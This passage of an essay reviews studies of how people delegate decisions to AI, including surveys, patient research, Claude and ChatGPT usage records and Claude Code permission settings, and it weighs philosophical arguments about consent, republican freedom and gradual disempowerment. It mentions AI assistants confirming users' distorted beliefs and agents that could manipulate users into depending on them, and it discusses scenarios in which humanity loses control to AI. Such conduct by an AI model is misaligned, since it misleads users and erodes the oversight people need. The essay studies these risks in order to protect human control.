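*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared advice and delegation in more personal decisions. Its 121 participants saw how three AI advisers responded to eight everyday dilemmas, then said which adviser, if any, they would use for six new tasks, such as apologizing to someone, choosing a charity or screening job candidates. They rejected all three in 12 percent of cases when the adviser would only advise them, and in 38 percent when it would act for them.

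A general dislike of AI can't explain this difference, because the advisers and the tasks were the same. A wish for control might explain it, but so might fear of mistakes, since bad advice does no harm if you ignore it. The choices were also hypothetical. Even so, people were willing to let an AI act for them in 62 percent of cases, and it made little difference whether the task was a personal message or a decision that affected other people.

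### What people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked about a wider range of decisions. They surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before and covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life. For one task from each area, each person said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it).

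| Area of life | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Most of the averages are close together, but individual answers varied widely. Across all areas, 15 percent of answers were for handing over the entire task and 16 percent for handing over none of it. In personal finance, 17 percent of answers were "the entire amount" and 19 percent were "none." Mental health stands out more, with 32 percent wanting no AI at all.

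Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. People who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected it to save them money. Concern about privacy made no clear difference.

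People who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less of it. This is the closest the survey came to measuring whether people want to keep a task for its own sake, but it has more to do with enjoying an activity than with having authority over it. Someone who loves cooking might want to make dinner herself but not care who picks the recipe.

The link with trust suggests that many people are reluctant to delegate because they doubt the AI's competence. It doesn't prove this, because "trust" may also cover whether people think the AI will act in their interests, or whether they are comfortable with machines in general. The sample was also unusually favorable to AI, with 62 percent holding a positive view of it, so other Americans might delegate less.

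Wheeler and colleagues emphasize a wish for "bounded autonomy," in which an AI does much of the work while the person stays involved or has the final say. Some people described this arrangement, including one who wanted an AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment."

However, few people asked for such a check. Everyone who wanted at least some AI help could describe in their own words how the AI should do the task. Only 8.8 percent of the usable answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what it did. 48 percent were requests for the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and 66 percent were requests for it to help, suggest or work alongside the person.

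The 8.8 percent probably understates how many people want oversight, because the question didn't mention it and many people may assume they can cancel a booking or rewrite an email. Those who wanted help instead of a finished result would also have kept some control by doing part of the task. But the answers suggest that for something like scheduling an appointment, most people think first about getting it done, rather than about keeping the final say.

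### Doctors who use AI

In medicine, patients often leave decisions to someone else already, so many of those who reject AI are choosing between delegates.

Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, reviewed 19 studies of 2,114 cancer patients. Nine of the studies asked who should provide care, and most patients preferred a doctor using AI over a doctor alone or AI alone. In one study, 166 of 199 patients preferred this combination for screening. Some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly when it was more accurate.

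Other patients would rather rely on a person than on AI. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 people in Germany who were about to have a hip replaced. For two-thirds of them, a doctor put their questions to ChatGPT and read out its answers. Most patients said they would prefer a human clinician to an AI-only assistant, even if the clinician gave less accurate information.

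The question was about who explains an operation, not who decides on it, and patients' apparent dislike of the machine itself may instead be a wish to have a doctor there for comfort or to answer for mistakes. They may also have doubted that an AI would be more accurate. The researchers found errors in 15 of ChatGPT's 39 answers without access to the hospital's own information, and in 5 of 52 with it. The model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so patients might find a newer one easier to trust.

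Americans in a later survey were more wary of AI, even as a doctor's tool. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 people in November 2025 whom they would trust most with a complex diagnosis, but did not offer AI alone as an option. Sixty-three percent chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 27 percent a doctor who then checked with AI, and 8 percent an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviewed.

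These results conflict with the cancer studies, in which most patients wanted doctors to use AI. Serious illness might make people more open to any tool that could help. The wording may also matter, since "based only on their own expertise" could suggest a confident doctor, while "uses AI to confirm it" could suggest an unsure one. Kirchberger also cites a large American study in which people were almost evenly split between a human specialist and an "AI clinic," so no single survey gives a reliable figure.

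### An AI proxy at the end of life

A patient who can no longer communicate can't control her treatment, but she may be able to influence who speaks for her. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* describes an AI system that Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built to represent people in decisions about resuscitation and tested with 15 adults in Singapore. Six of the participants couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

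Participants told the system what they valued, for example how much pain they would accept for a longer life. They then imagined five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each one, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the system's recommendation and said whether they agreed. Their answers in one round influenced the system's recommendation in the next.

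They agreed with the system's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases, but in nine of those the recommendation was the opposite of what they had just chosen. The recommendations therefore matched their original choices in only 56 cases, or 75 percent. Human proxies wrongly predict patients' wishes about a third of the time, but the comparison is rough because users had just told this system what they wanted.

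In those nine cases, the system's reasoning may have helped people see what mattered to them. It may also have led them to abandon a sincere choice, which would be a serious fault in a proxy meant to represent them.

Participants imagined that such a system could help them work out their wishes, teach them about the decisions they might face, defend their wishes if relatives disagreed, or act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. One participant said that it "just followed what I want." Someone who wants a proxy like that is trying to keep control for when she can no longer decide for herself, so her willingness to appoint an AI isn't evidence that she values control less.

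### Control, the machine or its competence

Different comparisons can isolate different reasons for refusing AI, but each has a weakness.

| Comparison | What it can isolate | What could confuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The same AI, with and without a right to override | A wish for control | Overriding can also prevent mistakes |
| An AI and a human, with no right to override either | A dislike of machines | People may think the human is more competent |
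| The same AI, with and without proof of its record | Doubts about competence | People may not believe the proof |

Doubts about competence probably explain more refusals than the other two reasons. People want AI to do more when they trust it more, and the players in Zhu and colleagues' games who trusted AI more at the start also used it more. If competence is the main issue, delegation should become more common as AI systems improve and people gain experience with them. But the pricing experiment suggests that experience can also make people less willing to delegate if the results disappoint them.

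How much people dislike delegating to a machine seems to depend on the kind of decision. Young adults in an investment experiment hardly cared whether a person or an algorithm managed their money, but most hip patients wanted a human even if the AI was more accurate. In a survey about government, two-thirds of people rejected AI rule-makers under a similar condition. People may also prefer a machine to a human, for instance when they want it to cheat for them.

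The wish for control is the hardest to measure. People consistently prefer AI that they can overrule, but none of these studies separates the intrinsic value of that right from its usefulness. They therefore can't show how large the intrinsic value is, or even that it is positive.

A better experiment could adapt the method that Bartling and colleagues used in Zurich. Suppose a participant knows that she gets 60 percent of quiz questions right, and earns money for each correct answer. She writes down her answers first, so delegating saves her no work. She then states the minimum accuracy she would require before letting a human expert's answers replace hers, and the minimum she would require of an AI. She would have no right to override the answers of either.

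If she cared only about the money, both figures would be 60 percent. If she says 70 for the human and 75 for the AI, she wants 10 extra points of accuracy before handing the decision to anyone, and another 5 before handing it to a machine. The researchers would need to let her watch both delegates answer practice questions, so that she believed what she was told about their accuracy. They should also wait until the end to give her any results, and then tell her only her total earnings, because she might otherwise keep or give up a decision to avoid regretting a particular answer.

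## Records of how people use AI assistants and agents

People who answer surveys about AI often have to imagine a system that acts for them, but the companies that run AI assistants have records of what people do with real ones. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI chat service. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Anthropic.

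### Rating 1.5 million conversations

The researchers looked for three things that could leave users with less control over their own lives:

- distorted beliefs, for example when the AI confirms a user's theory that colleagues are spying on them
- delegated value judgments, for example when a user asks whether their partner is a bad person and accepts the verdict
- outsourced personal decisions, for example when a user asks what to text a date and sends the AI's words unchanged

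To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations, and the researchers saw only statistics and summaries. One model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each of the three problems in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

In a test, more than 95 percent of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, since a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The table gives the figures from Anthropic's summary of the study.

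| Problem | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Delegated value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Outsourced personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In the last row, a mild case might be a user who asks "should I send this now?" In a moderate case, the user regularly leaves some significant decisions to the AI, and in a severe case they do so across many areas of life. About 3 percent of conversations involved some such outsourcing, but only about 1 in 180 of those was severe.

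The rates also varied by subject: about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 5 percent for health and less than 1 percent for software. About 40 percent of conversations involved software, so the overall rates understate how often people hand over judgment when they discuss personal matters.

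### Deferring without being disempowered

These figures don't measure how many people want to defer. Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered if their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. They write that deference need not involve any of these. Children defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority.

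On this definition, the same act of delegation can disempower one person and not another. Scanlon wanted to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, so letting an AI pick it because he was short of time would go against his values. A husband who only wanted his wife to like the present would not be disempowered by doing the same. Someone who decides entirely alone but relies on a false belief is also disempowered.

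A small group of users seemed to want someone else in authority. They called Claude "Master," asked its permission for everyday decisions and wrote things like "I submit." This looks more like a wish to give up authority itself than anything in the experiments, but it was very rare. Users showed moderate or severe signs of treating the AI as an authority in 539 conversations, about 1 in 2,800. In the most common type, they treated it as an expert or mentor, which is ordinary deference to knowledge. Some of the others were role-play, and some users had made the AI call them master.

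### High ratings and later regret

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given a response a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three problems and across subjects.

Some users later regretted what they had done. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives and former partners messages that the AI had written or coached, then told the AI things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about one for every 50 conversations with moderate or severe outsourcing of personal decisions. The true figure is probably higher, because many people who regret a message won't go back and tell the AI.

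Conversations with signs that users had acted on the AI's output had below-average ratings. Anthropic describes this as a reversal, in which people like these exchanges at the time but rate them poorly after acting on them. However, the researchers often identified these cases by the regret users expressed, so low ratings were almost guaranteed. Someone who sent the AI's message and was pleased with the reply would probably not have been included.

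Sharma and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the high ratings. Short-term approval may be a poor guide to what is good for people, or the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer." The ratings for distorted beliefs provide little evidence for the second explanation, because people like to hear that they are right whether or not they want to delegate. The ratings for outsourced decisions are more relevant, but someone who asks for a finished message and gets one has a good reason to be pleased, whatever they think about giving up control.

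The researchers recommend further study through interviews, records that follow people across many conversations, and randomized trials. A trial could give half its participants an assistant that makes personal decisions for them and the other half an assistant that helps them work out what they want. After some months, everyone would try the other assistant and then choose which to keep. Many people would probably abandon the assistant that decides for them after seeing the results if short-term ratings are misleading, but keep it if they have a lasting wish to defer. They might also keep it only to save effort, so the two assistants would have to require about the same amount of work.

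### Asking for advice and handing over tasks

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6 percent of a large sample of conversations from March and April 2026. Three-quarters of these conversations were about health, careers, relationships or money. People pushed back against Claude's answers in 21 percent of the conversations about relationships, which suggests that they had not simply left the decision to Claude.

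OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into "asking," "doing" and "expressing." In its 2025 study, described in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*, nearly half of use was asking for information and 40 percent was doing, which means having ChatGPT produce something or complete a task. OpenAI concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser. By August 2026, the company was emphasizing a move toward doing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, though asking still leads outside work. But "doing" includes tasks such as editing a paragraph, which may involve no decision the user cares about.

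The balance between delegation and collaboration has shifted in both directions. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people handed over a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 percent. Two months later, a broader measure of automated use had fallen by 4 percentage points to 45 percent, while collaboration had risen to 52 percent. Anthropic cited product changes as one possible reason. PPC Land reported that collaboration was at 53 percent in February 2026. As with Sweden's pension funds, people's desire for control is unlikely to have changed this quickly.

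How much people delegate seems to depend a good deal on the product they use. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can read files, run commands and carry out long tasks. Anthropic (2026) found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products and a single instruction in Claude Code. People delegated more in Claude Code even when both products used the same model. Some may have picked Claude Code because they wanted to delegate, but the design of a chat window also encourages people to keep talking.

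Workplaces also affect whether people use agents. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex over 28 days, Codex users made up less than 1 percent of those with personal accounts, 17.3 percent of those with accounts through an organization, and almost everyone at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in skills, access to files and what managers expect, so an employee who delegates to Codex may be doing what her employer wants.

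People are also delegating longer tasks. In the first half of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold. The share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

### Which decisions people keep

People can delegate a long task and still make many of the decisions in it. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made on average about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

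People who knew more about the task delegated more of the work. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with about 5 for a novice. Experts can say exactly what they want and tell whether they got it. In the delegation inequality, this lowers b², the loss from a delegate whose choices don't suit them. So their willingness to delegate doesn't show that they care less about control.

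Almost all these figures come from companies that sell the products and may want to show that people use them for serious work but stay in charge. Anthropic has let three outside research groups study its data and publish whatever they found, subject only to restrictions that protect privacy, confidential information and accuracy. Anthropic (2026) reports that a Stanford group found that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced.

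This finding agrees with Anthropic's research, but both rely on Claude to classify conversations that researchers cannot read. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories and that such errors are hard to catch.

### Approving each action or letting the agent run

Claude Code originally asked for permission before many of its actions, though users could turn these requests off. The Decoder reports that, in a study Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent run without any of these requests in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had used it for 750 sessions or more.

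Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. The two trends are compatible because users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, while those who approve every action have little need to interrupt. Experienced users seem to have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it.

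Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action, but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of sessions began with permission requests turned off. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate is reasonable, but Anthropic suspects that many users approved them by reflex, which would leave those users in control in name only.

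In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, rather than the user, the default reviewer of the agent's actions for most Claude Code subscribers. In October, it announced that it would extend this default to most of its other apps. Future records will be harder to interpret because a user who never approves an action may have chosen automated review or may never have looked at the settings.

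### Comparing the records with surveys

In surveys and experiments, people usually prefer an AI that they can overrule. Many users of coding agents turn off the requests that let them check each action. This only partly conflicts with that preference, because these users can still set the goal, reject a plan, stop the agent and discard its work. They may want to oversee the result without checking every command.

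Interviews and surveys of users support this. Anthropic's employees are about as familiar with AI agents as anyone, yet most told the company they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of their work. They preferred to hand over tasks that were boring, unimportant or easy to check. One engineer was less likely to use Claude for tasks that seemed more exciting, possibly to keep the enjoyment of the work rather than authority over it.

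In a 2026 survey that Anthropic linked to the usage records of about 9,700 people, over half hoped for a future where they collaborate with AI on meaningful work or where their careers still matter. Just over half hoped that AI would take over tedious tasks. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their jobs, including their autonomy at work. However, the respondents were regular Claude users who chose to answer. About 30 percent worked in computing or mathematical jobs, and only 12 percent were women.

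Convenience could explain most of what the records show. Turning off permission requests saves a few seconds per request, which lowers c, the effort of deciding, and the user can turn them back on. A user who turns them off may still value control a great deal but not want to keep clicking "yes." The records would be more informative if companies sometimes offered users two equally convenient agents, one that left the final decision to them and one that made it for them.

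## Arguments about AI systems that take over decisions

Someone who turns off an AI agent's permission requests has agreed to let it act without asking. According to what we might call the argument from consent, that agreement is all that matters:

1. People often prefer not to decide.
2. Respecting people means letting them delegate decisions they would rather not make.
3. An AI system that makes only the decisions people invite it to make is doing what they asked.
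4. Therefore, it wrongs no one.

The claim that people often prefer not to decide is easy to defend because it only has to be true of some people and some decisions. But the evidence for it mostly concerns decisions that people could take back. Patients who let their doctor choose a treatment can still refuse it, and people are more willing to use an AI that they can overrule. An argument for AI systems that people cannot remove would also need evidence that people want to give up the right to take decisions back.

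### When making people choose is paternalistic

Sunstein argues in *Requiring Choice is a Form of Paternalism* (2017) that requiring people to decide for themselves can be paternalistic because it overrides their wish not to choose. His *Forcing People to Choose is Paternalistic* compares forced choices to a tax on people's limited attention. It also suggests that forcing people to choose may violate Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others.

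The burden of making decisions is heaviest for people with little time or knowledge. A rich man can pay an accountant to deal with his pension, insurance and electricity contract. A single mother with two jobs has to do it herself or leave it undone. A cheap AI agent could do much of what the accountant does, and she could spend the time choosing a school for her son, which she cares about far more.

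She may also lose nothing of value by giving up the choice of electricity contract. *Do we have too much choice* describes a "Sufficiency View," on which more choice improves neither well-being nor autonomy once people have enough. It lists Gerald Dworkin among the philosophers who hold this view or a similar one.

However, making people choose is paternalistic only if the aim is to benefit them. For example, a law might require a human manager to make the final decision about firing someone. If the law is meant to protect the worker, it isn't paternalistic toward the manager, even if the manager would rather leave the decision to software.

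The people who benefit most from delegating decisions to a good AI agent are also the least able to notice when an agent chooses badly. If an agent picks an overpriced electricity contract for a mother, she may never find out. She needs permission to use the agent, but she also needs someone to check its choices.

### Delegation and surrender

The popularity of delegation suggests, at most, that people value deciding who decides. A defender of the intrinsic value of control might say it shows that people value decision rights, because delegating is a way of exercising control. But people can use a right without valuing it for its own sake. A woman who gives away a piano she inherited is exercising her rights as its owner, and she may be glad that nobody could give it away without asking her, but that doesn't mean she values owning a piano.

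Dworkin's account of autonomy helps explain when a decision to delegate is really a person's own. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he describes autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper preferences and values. A woman who gambles online and wishes she didn't might tell the AI agent that manages her bank account to block payments to betting sites, even if she later begs it to allow them. This leaves her fewer options, but on Dworkin's account the decision is her own because she is acting on the desire she endorses.

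A person's agreement to let an AI agent handle her money would be poor evidence of what she really wanted if the agent had spent months telling her that she was hopeless with it. A company that earns more when people delegate more has a reason to design its agent to manipulate them this way. People can also change their minds on reflection. Some Claude users, for example, sent messages the AI had written and later regretted it.

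Dworkin's account doesn't limit how much a person may hand over. He accepts that someone could, on reflection, endorse a life of obeying orders.

In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that we should usually let people make their own arrangements, because a voluntary choice is evidence that the arrangement is good for them, or at least bearable. But he thinks the law is right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. Someone who stays in a job keeps providing evidence that it is at least bearable, but a slave can't leave, so the fact that he stays is no evidence that he wants to. "It is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom," Mill writes. He thinks the same reasoning applies well beyond slavery, and that people should have some freedom to withdraw from perhaps any agreement that isn't about money.

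On this view, the gambler should be allowed a block that she can lift with a day's notice, but not a permanent one, even if she wants it now. With a permanent block she would be surrendering the decision rather than delegating it, because she could never take it back.

This point may be hard to identify, because people rarely hand over control of their lives in a single contract. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of humanity as losing influence and permanently losing any realistic means to restore it. The word "realistic" matters for individuals too, because after twenty years the gambler may still have the right to dismiss her agent but have no idea which accounts she holds or how to run them.

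People also become dependent on human experts, and we don't usually call that surrender. Someone who has forgotten how to do her taxes can hire a different accountant. Likewise, the gambler doesn't need to know how to do the agent's job, as long as she can find another agent that will do it on her terms.

### Replacing a delegate and holding it to account

People can usually replace their doctors, financial advisers and political representatives, compare them with others and hold them accountable. Some of these things are easier to do with AI systems than with human delegates, and others are harder.

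An AI assistant can be easier to replace than a doctor because there is no waiting list or awkward conversation. But leaving becomes harder as the assistant collects records and learns its user's habits. Many people also don't leave when they should, like the Swedish savers who stayed with a fund company after a scandal.

A user can compare answers from three AI systems in a minute, while few patients consult three surgeons. But systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be less reassuring than agreement among surgeons.

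AI systems are harder to hold accountable than doctors, who can lose their licenses, or politicians, who can lose their seats. An AI system can't pay compensation, and people acting as jurors often shifted its share of the fault to the user or the victim. The company that made the system can pay, but Hamilton argues in *Digital Domination* (2025) that governments struggle to hold technology companies accountable because the companies operate across borders and innovate quickly. His main examples are targeted advertising and social media, where users never asked an algorithm to decide for them. The argument is weaker for an assistant that people choose and can stop using.

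In political philosophy, republicans define freedom as not being subject to another's unchecked power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of slaves whose master mostly leaves them alone. Republicans don't consider these slaves free, because the master could start interfering whenever he liked, whereas people who define freedom as just the absence of interference would have to call them fairly free. By the same reasoning, republicans would want to know what stops an AI company from mistreating its users, even if it treats them well now.

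Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power unchecked. Some think power is acceptable if it is constrained by effective rules that everyone knows. Others think the people subject to it must control it. Philip Pettit illustrates the second view with Andrea, who gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob has power over Andrea, but he answers to her for how he uses it.

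The gambler's agent seems to pass the same test, since it blocks her payments on her instructions. But unlike Bob, who has no employer, the agent is run by a company that could change how it treats her and every other customer with a single update. She could leave, but losing one customer would hardly make the company reconsider. A republican could therefore approve of the agent and still object to the company's power over it.

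Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that automation could bring people closer to the republican ideal because an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and is never hungry or in a bad mood. But they say that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions.

The claim that an algorithm has no will is more plausible for a fixed loan formula than for an agent that makes its own plans. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) warns that, as people increasingly rely on vast and inscrutable AI models, power may become concentrated more in the systems than in the people who deploy them. If so, holding the deploying company accountable might not be enough.

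The best reply to the republican objection is that users, unlike slaves, agreed to the arrangement. But Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* that a government is legitimate only if its citizens share equally in controlling what it does. He denies that individual consent makes a government legitimate. He also denies that good results are enough, since they would justify a benevolent despot.

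But Pettit is writing about states, which people can't easily leave. People don't demand an equal share in controlling someone else's accountant. The republican objection is therefore weak when people have several good AI systems to choose from and can manage without any of them. It becomes much stronger if people can't apply for a job, see a doctor or contest a fine without using one company's system, because their consent to the company's terms would then mean little.

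Some critics think the republican idea of freedom is just an obscure way to describe how secure people are against interference. If they are right, a company with a reliable record might pose little threat to freedom. Pettit replies that making a master kinder is different from reducing his power. On his view, a republican would object to a company with unchecked power over its users even if none of them valued control for its own sake (v = 0 in the delegation inequality).

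### Harmless choices that add up

Suppose a million households let the same AI agent choose their electricity supplier. Each household saves some time and money, and can go back to choosing for itself whenever it likes. But the company that runs the agent can largely decide which suppliers survive. The suppliers' workers and the households that don't use the agent never agreed to this.

Mill's defense of liberty covers decisions that concern only the people who make them. He says a person "ought not to be free to do as he likes in acting for another." The million households may each have chosen reasonably, but their consent doesn't show that the agent wrongs no one.

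*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how something similar could happen to a whole society. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. A government that relies on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. One that gets most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to, much as some governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens.

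Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. For example, if AI replaced most workers, a government could support them with money from taxes on AI. But they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them, so they would have less power to object if it treated them badly.

People could lose control to AI without anyone seizing power. Each company or government may hand over decisions because AI makes them faster or better than people do, and those that refuse may fall behind their competitors. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes people as granting AI power voluntarily, but a firm that must delegate or go bankrupt has little choice. Its owner might prefer that nobody delegate, but delegate only because everyone else has. If competition is the main cause, people could lose control even if nearly all of them valued it highly.

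In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if AI did all the work, some people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. He thinks it more likely that a few owners, executives and officials would gain power while most people lost it. He guesses that, if AI systems reliably did what people intended, everyone losing power would be about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that didn't do what people intended.

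One of the paper's authors replies in *Also very rough response* that people can keep formal power after losing real power, as in Britain, where taxes are still collected in the king's name although he has little say over them. A commenter objects that kings lost their power through rebellions and revolutions, so their history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. This dispute hardly affects the argument from consent, because most people will have lost influence they never agreed to give up, whether power passes to AI systems or to a few people.

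Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI shared our goals, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. In the delegation inequality, the loss from a delegate with different aims (b²) would then be tiny, while the loss from our own ignorance (σ²) might be large. This is a strong argument about results, and refusing to delegate could lead to avoidable deaths if AI made much better medical decisions than people did. But it isn't a reply to the republican objection to a benevolent despot, which is about who controls the decisions.

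Another of Davidson's objections is that people could deal with the problems as they appeared. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would reduce it, such as organized resistance. People may also act on what they expect AI to do before it happens, much as customers who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money.

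These are good reasons to doubt that society would slide smoothly into powerlessness. But people can resist only if they still have leverage. Workers can't achieve much by striking if AI can do their jobs, and voters can't achieve much if officials no longer control the systems that carry out the law. The prospect of resistance is therefore a reason to protect that leverage while people still have it.

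### Designing AI that people can overrule

The simplest proposal is to ask people which decisions they want to make. Sunstein argues that whether people should choose depends largely on the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 100 small purchases a month for a user and gets 5 percent of them wrong, and each mistake costs her $10. If she could catch every mistake by checking each purchase for two minutes, she would spend more than three hours to save $50. If the agent also had a 5 percent chance of choosing the wrong apartment, which would cost her $1,000, checking that choice would also save her $50 on average, but might take only half an hour. It would make sense for her to handle the apartment decision herself and delegate the shopping.

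A user's answers about what to delegate might change, and she might forget that she had given them. Many Swedish pensioners didn't know that they had moved their savings into traditional insurance. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements involving personal services should be binding only for a limited time. AI companies could similarly make each delegation expire after a year unless the user renewed it. Having to renew everything every week would bring back the work she wanted to avoid.

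With a veto window, an agent announces what it plans to do and gives the user a set time to object before acting. This saves the user work because she can approve a plan by doing nothing. But if she gets fifty notices a day, she will probably stop reading them, as many Claude Code users seem to approve permission requests by reflex. Veto windows would be more useful if agents kept them for decisions that are costly or hard to undo, such as selling a house.

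A personalized default goes further, because the agent predicts what the user would choose and does it unless she says otherwise. This could work well for choices such as savings rates, where people's needs differ and a good prediction would suit each person better than one standard rate. But people often keep defaults out of inertia, so their silence is weak evidence of consent, and the company controls how the agent makes its predictions. Personalized defaults are therefore best for decisions that are low-stakes, easy to reverse and mainly affect the user.

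Making it easy to dismiss an agent comes closest to meeting Mill's condition. A user who can't manage without the agent needs more than an off switch. She also needs her records in a form that she or another agent can use, and enough time to arrange a replacement. The gambler's 24-hour delay shows that taking a decision back doesn't have to be instant.

An agent could also consult people without giving them the final say. It might ask a user what she cares about, explain the options and then decide. Many people would probably like this, since nearly all patients in two large surveys wanted a voice in their care, including many who would leave the decision to the doctor. Consultation would also help the agent make choices that suit the user.

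Delegating private decisions to an AI agent can work well as long as the person can dismiss the agent. But for decisions that bind everyone, such as who qualifies for housing support, consulting people isn't enough, because they would still be subject to the system's power. Republican political theorists would want citizens to be able to challenge these decisions and change the rules behind them.

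None of these features would solve the problem with the electricity suppliers. Even if all one million households could veto every choice and leave at any time, the company would still have great power over the market as long as most stayed. Other people would need protection from that power, for example through independent audits, limits on market share or courts that can overturn the agent's decisions.

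Mill opposed banning the sale of alcohol, but he thought the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness justified the state in "imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees." The same argument could justify regulating companies that profit when people delegate more than is good for them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing the revenue that AI generates. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around the rules when the forbidden uses are more valuable. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind those that don't. They also suggest developing AI delegates that advocate for people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. Such delegates could give people a voice in politics without making them do all the work, but people would need to be able to replace the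 delegates and hold them accountable. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.
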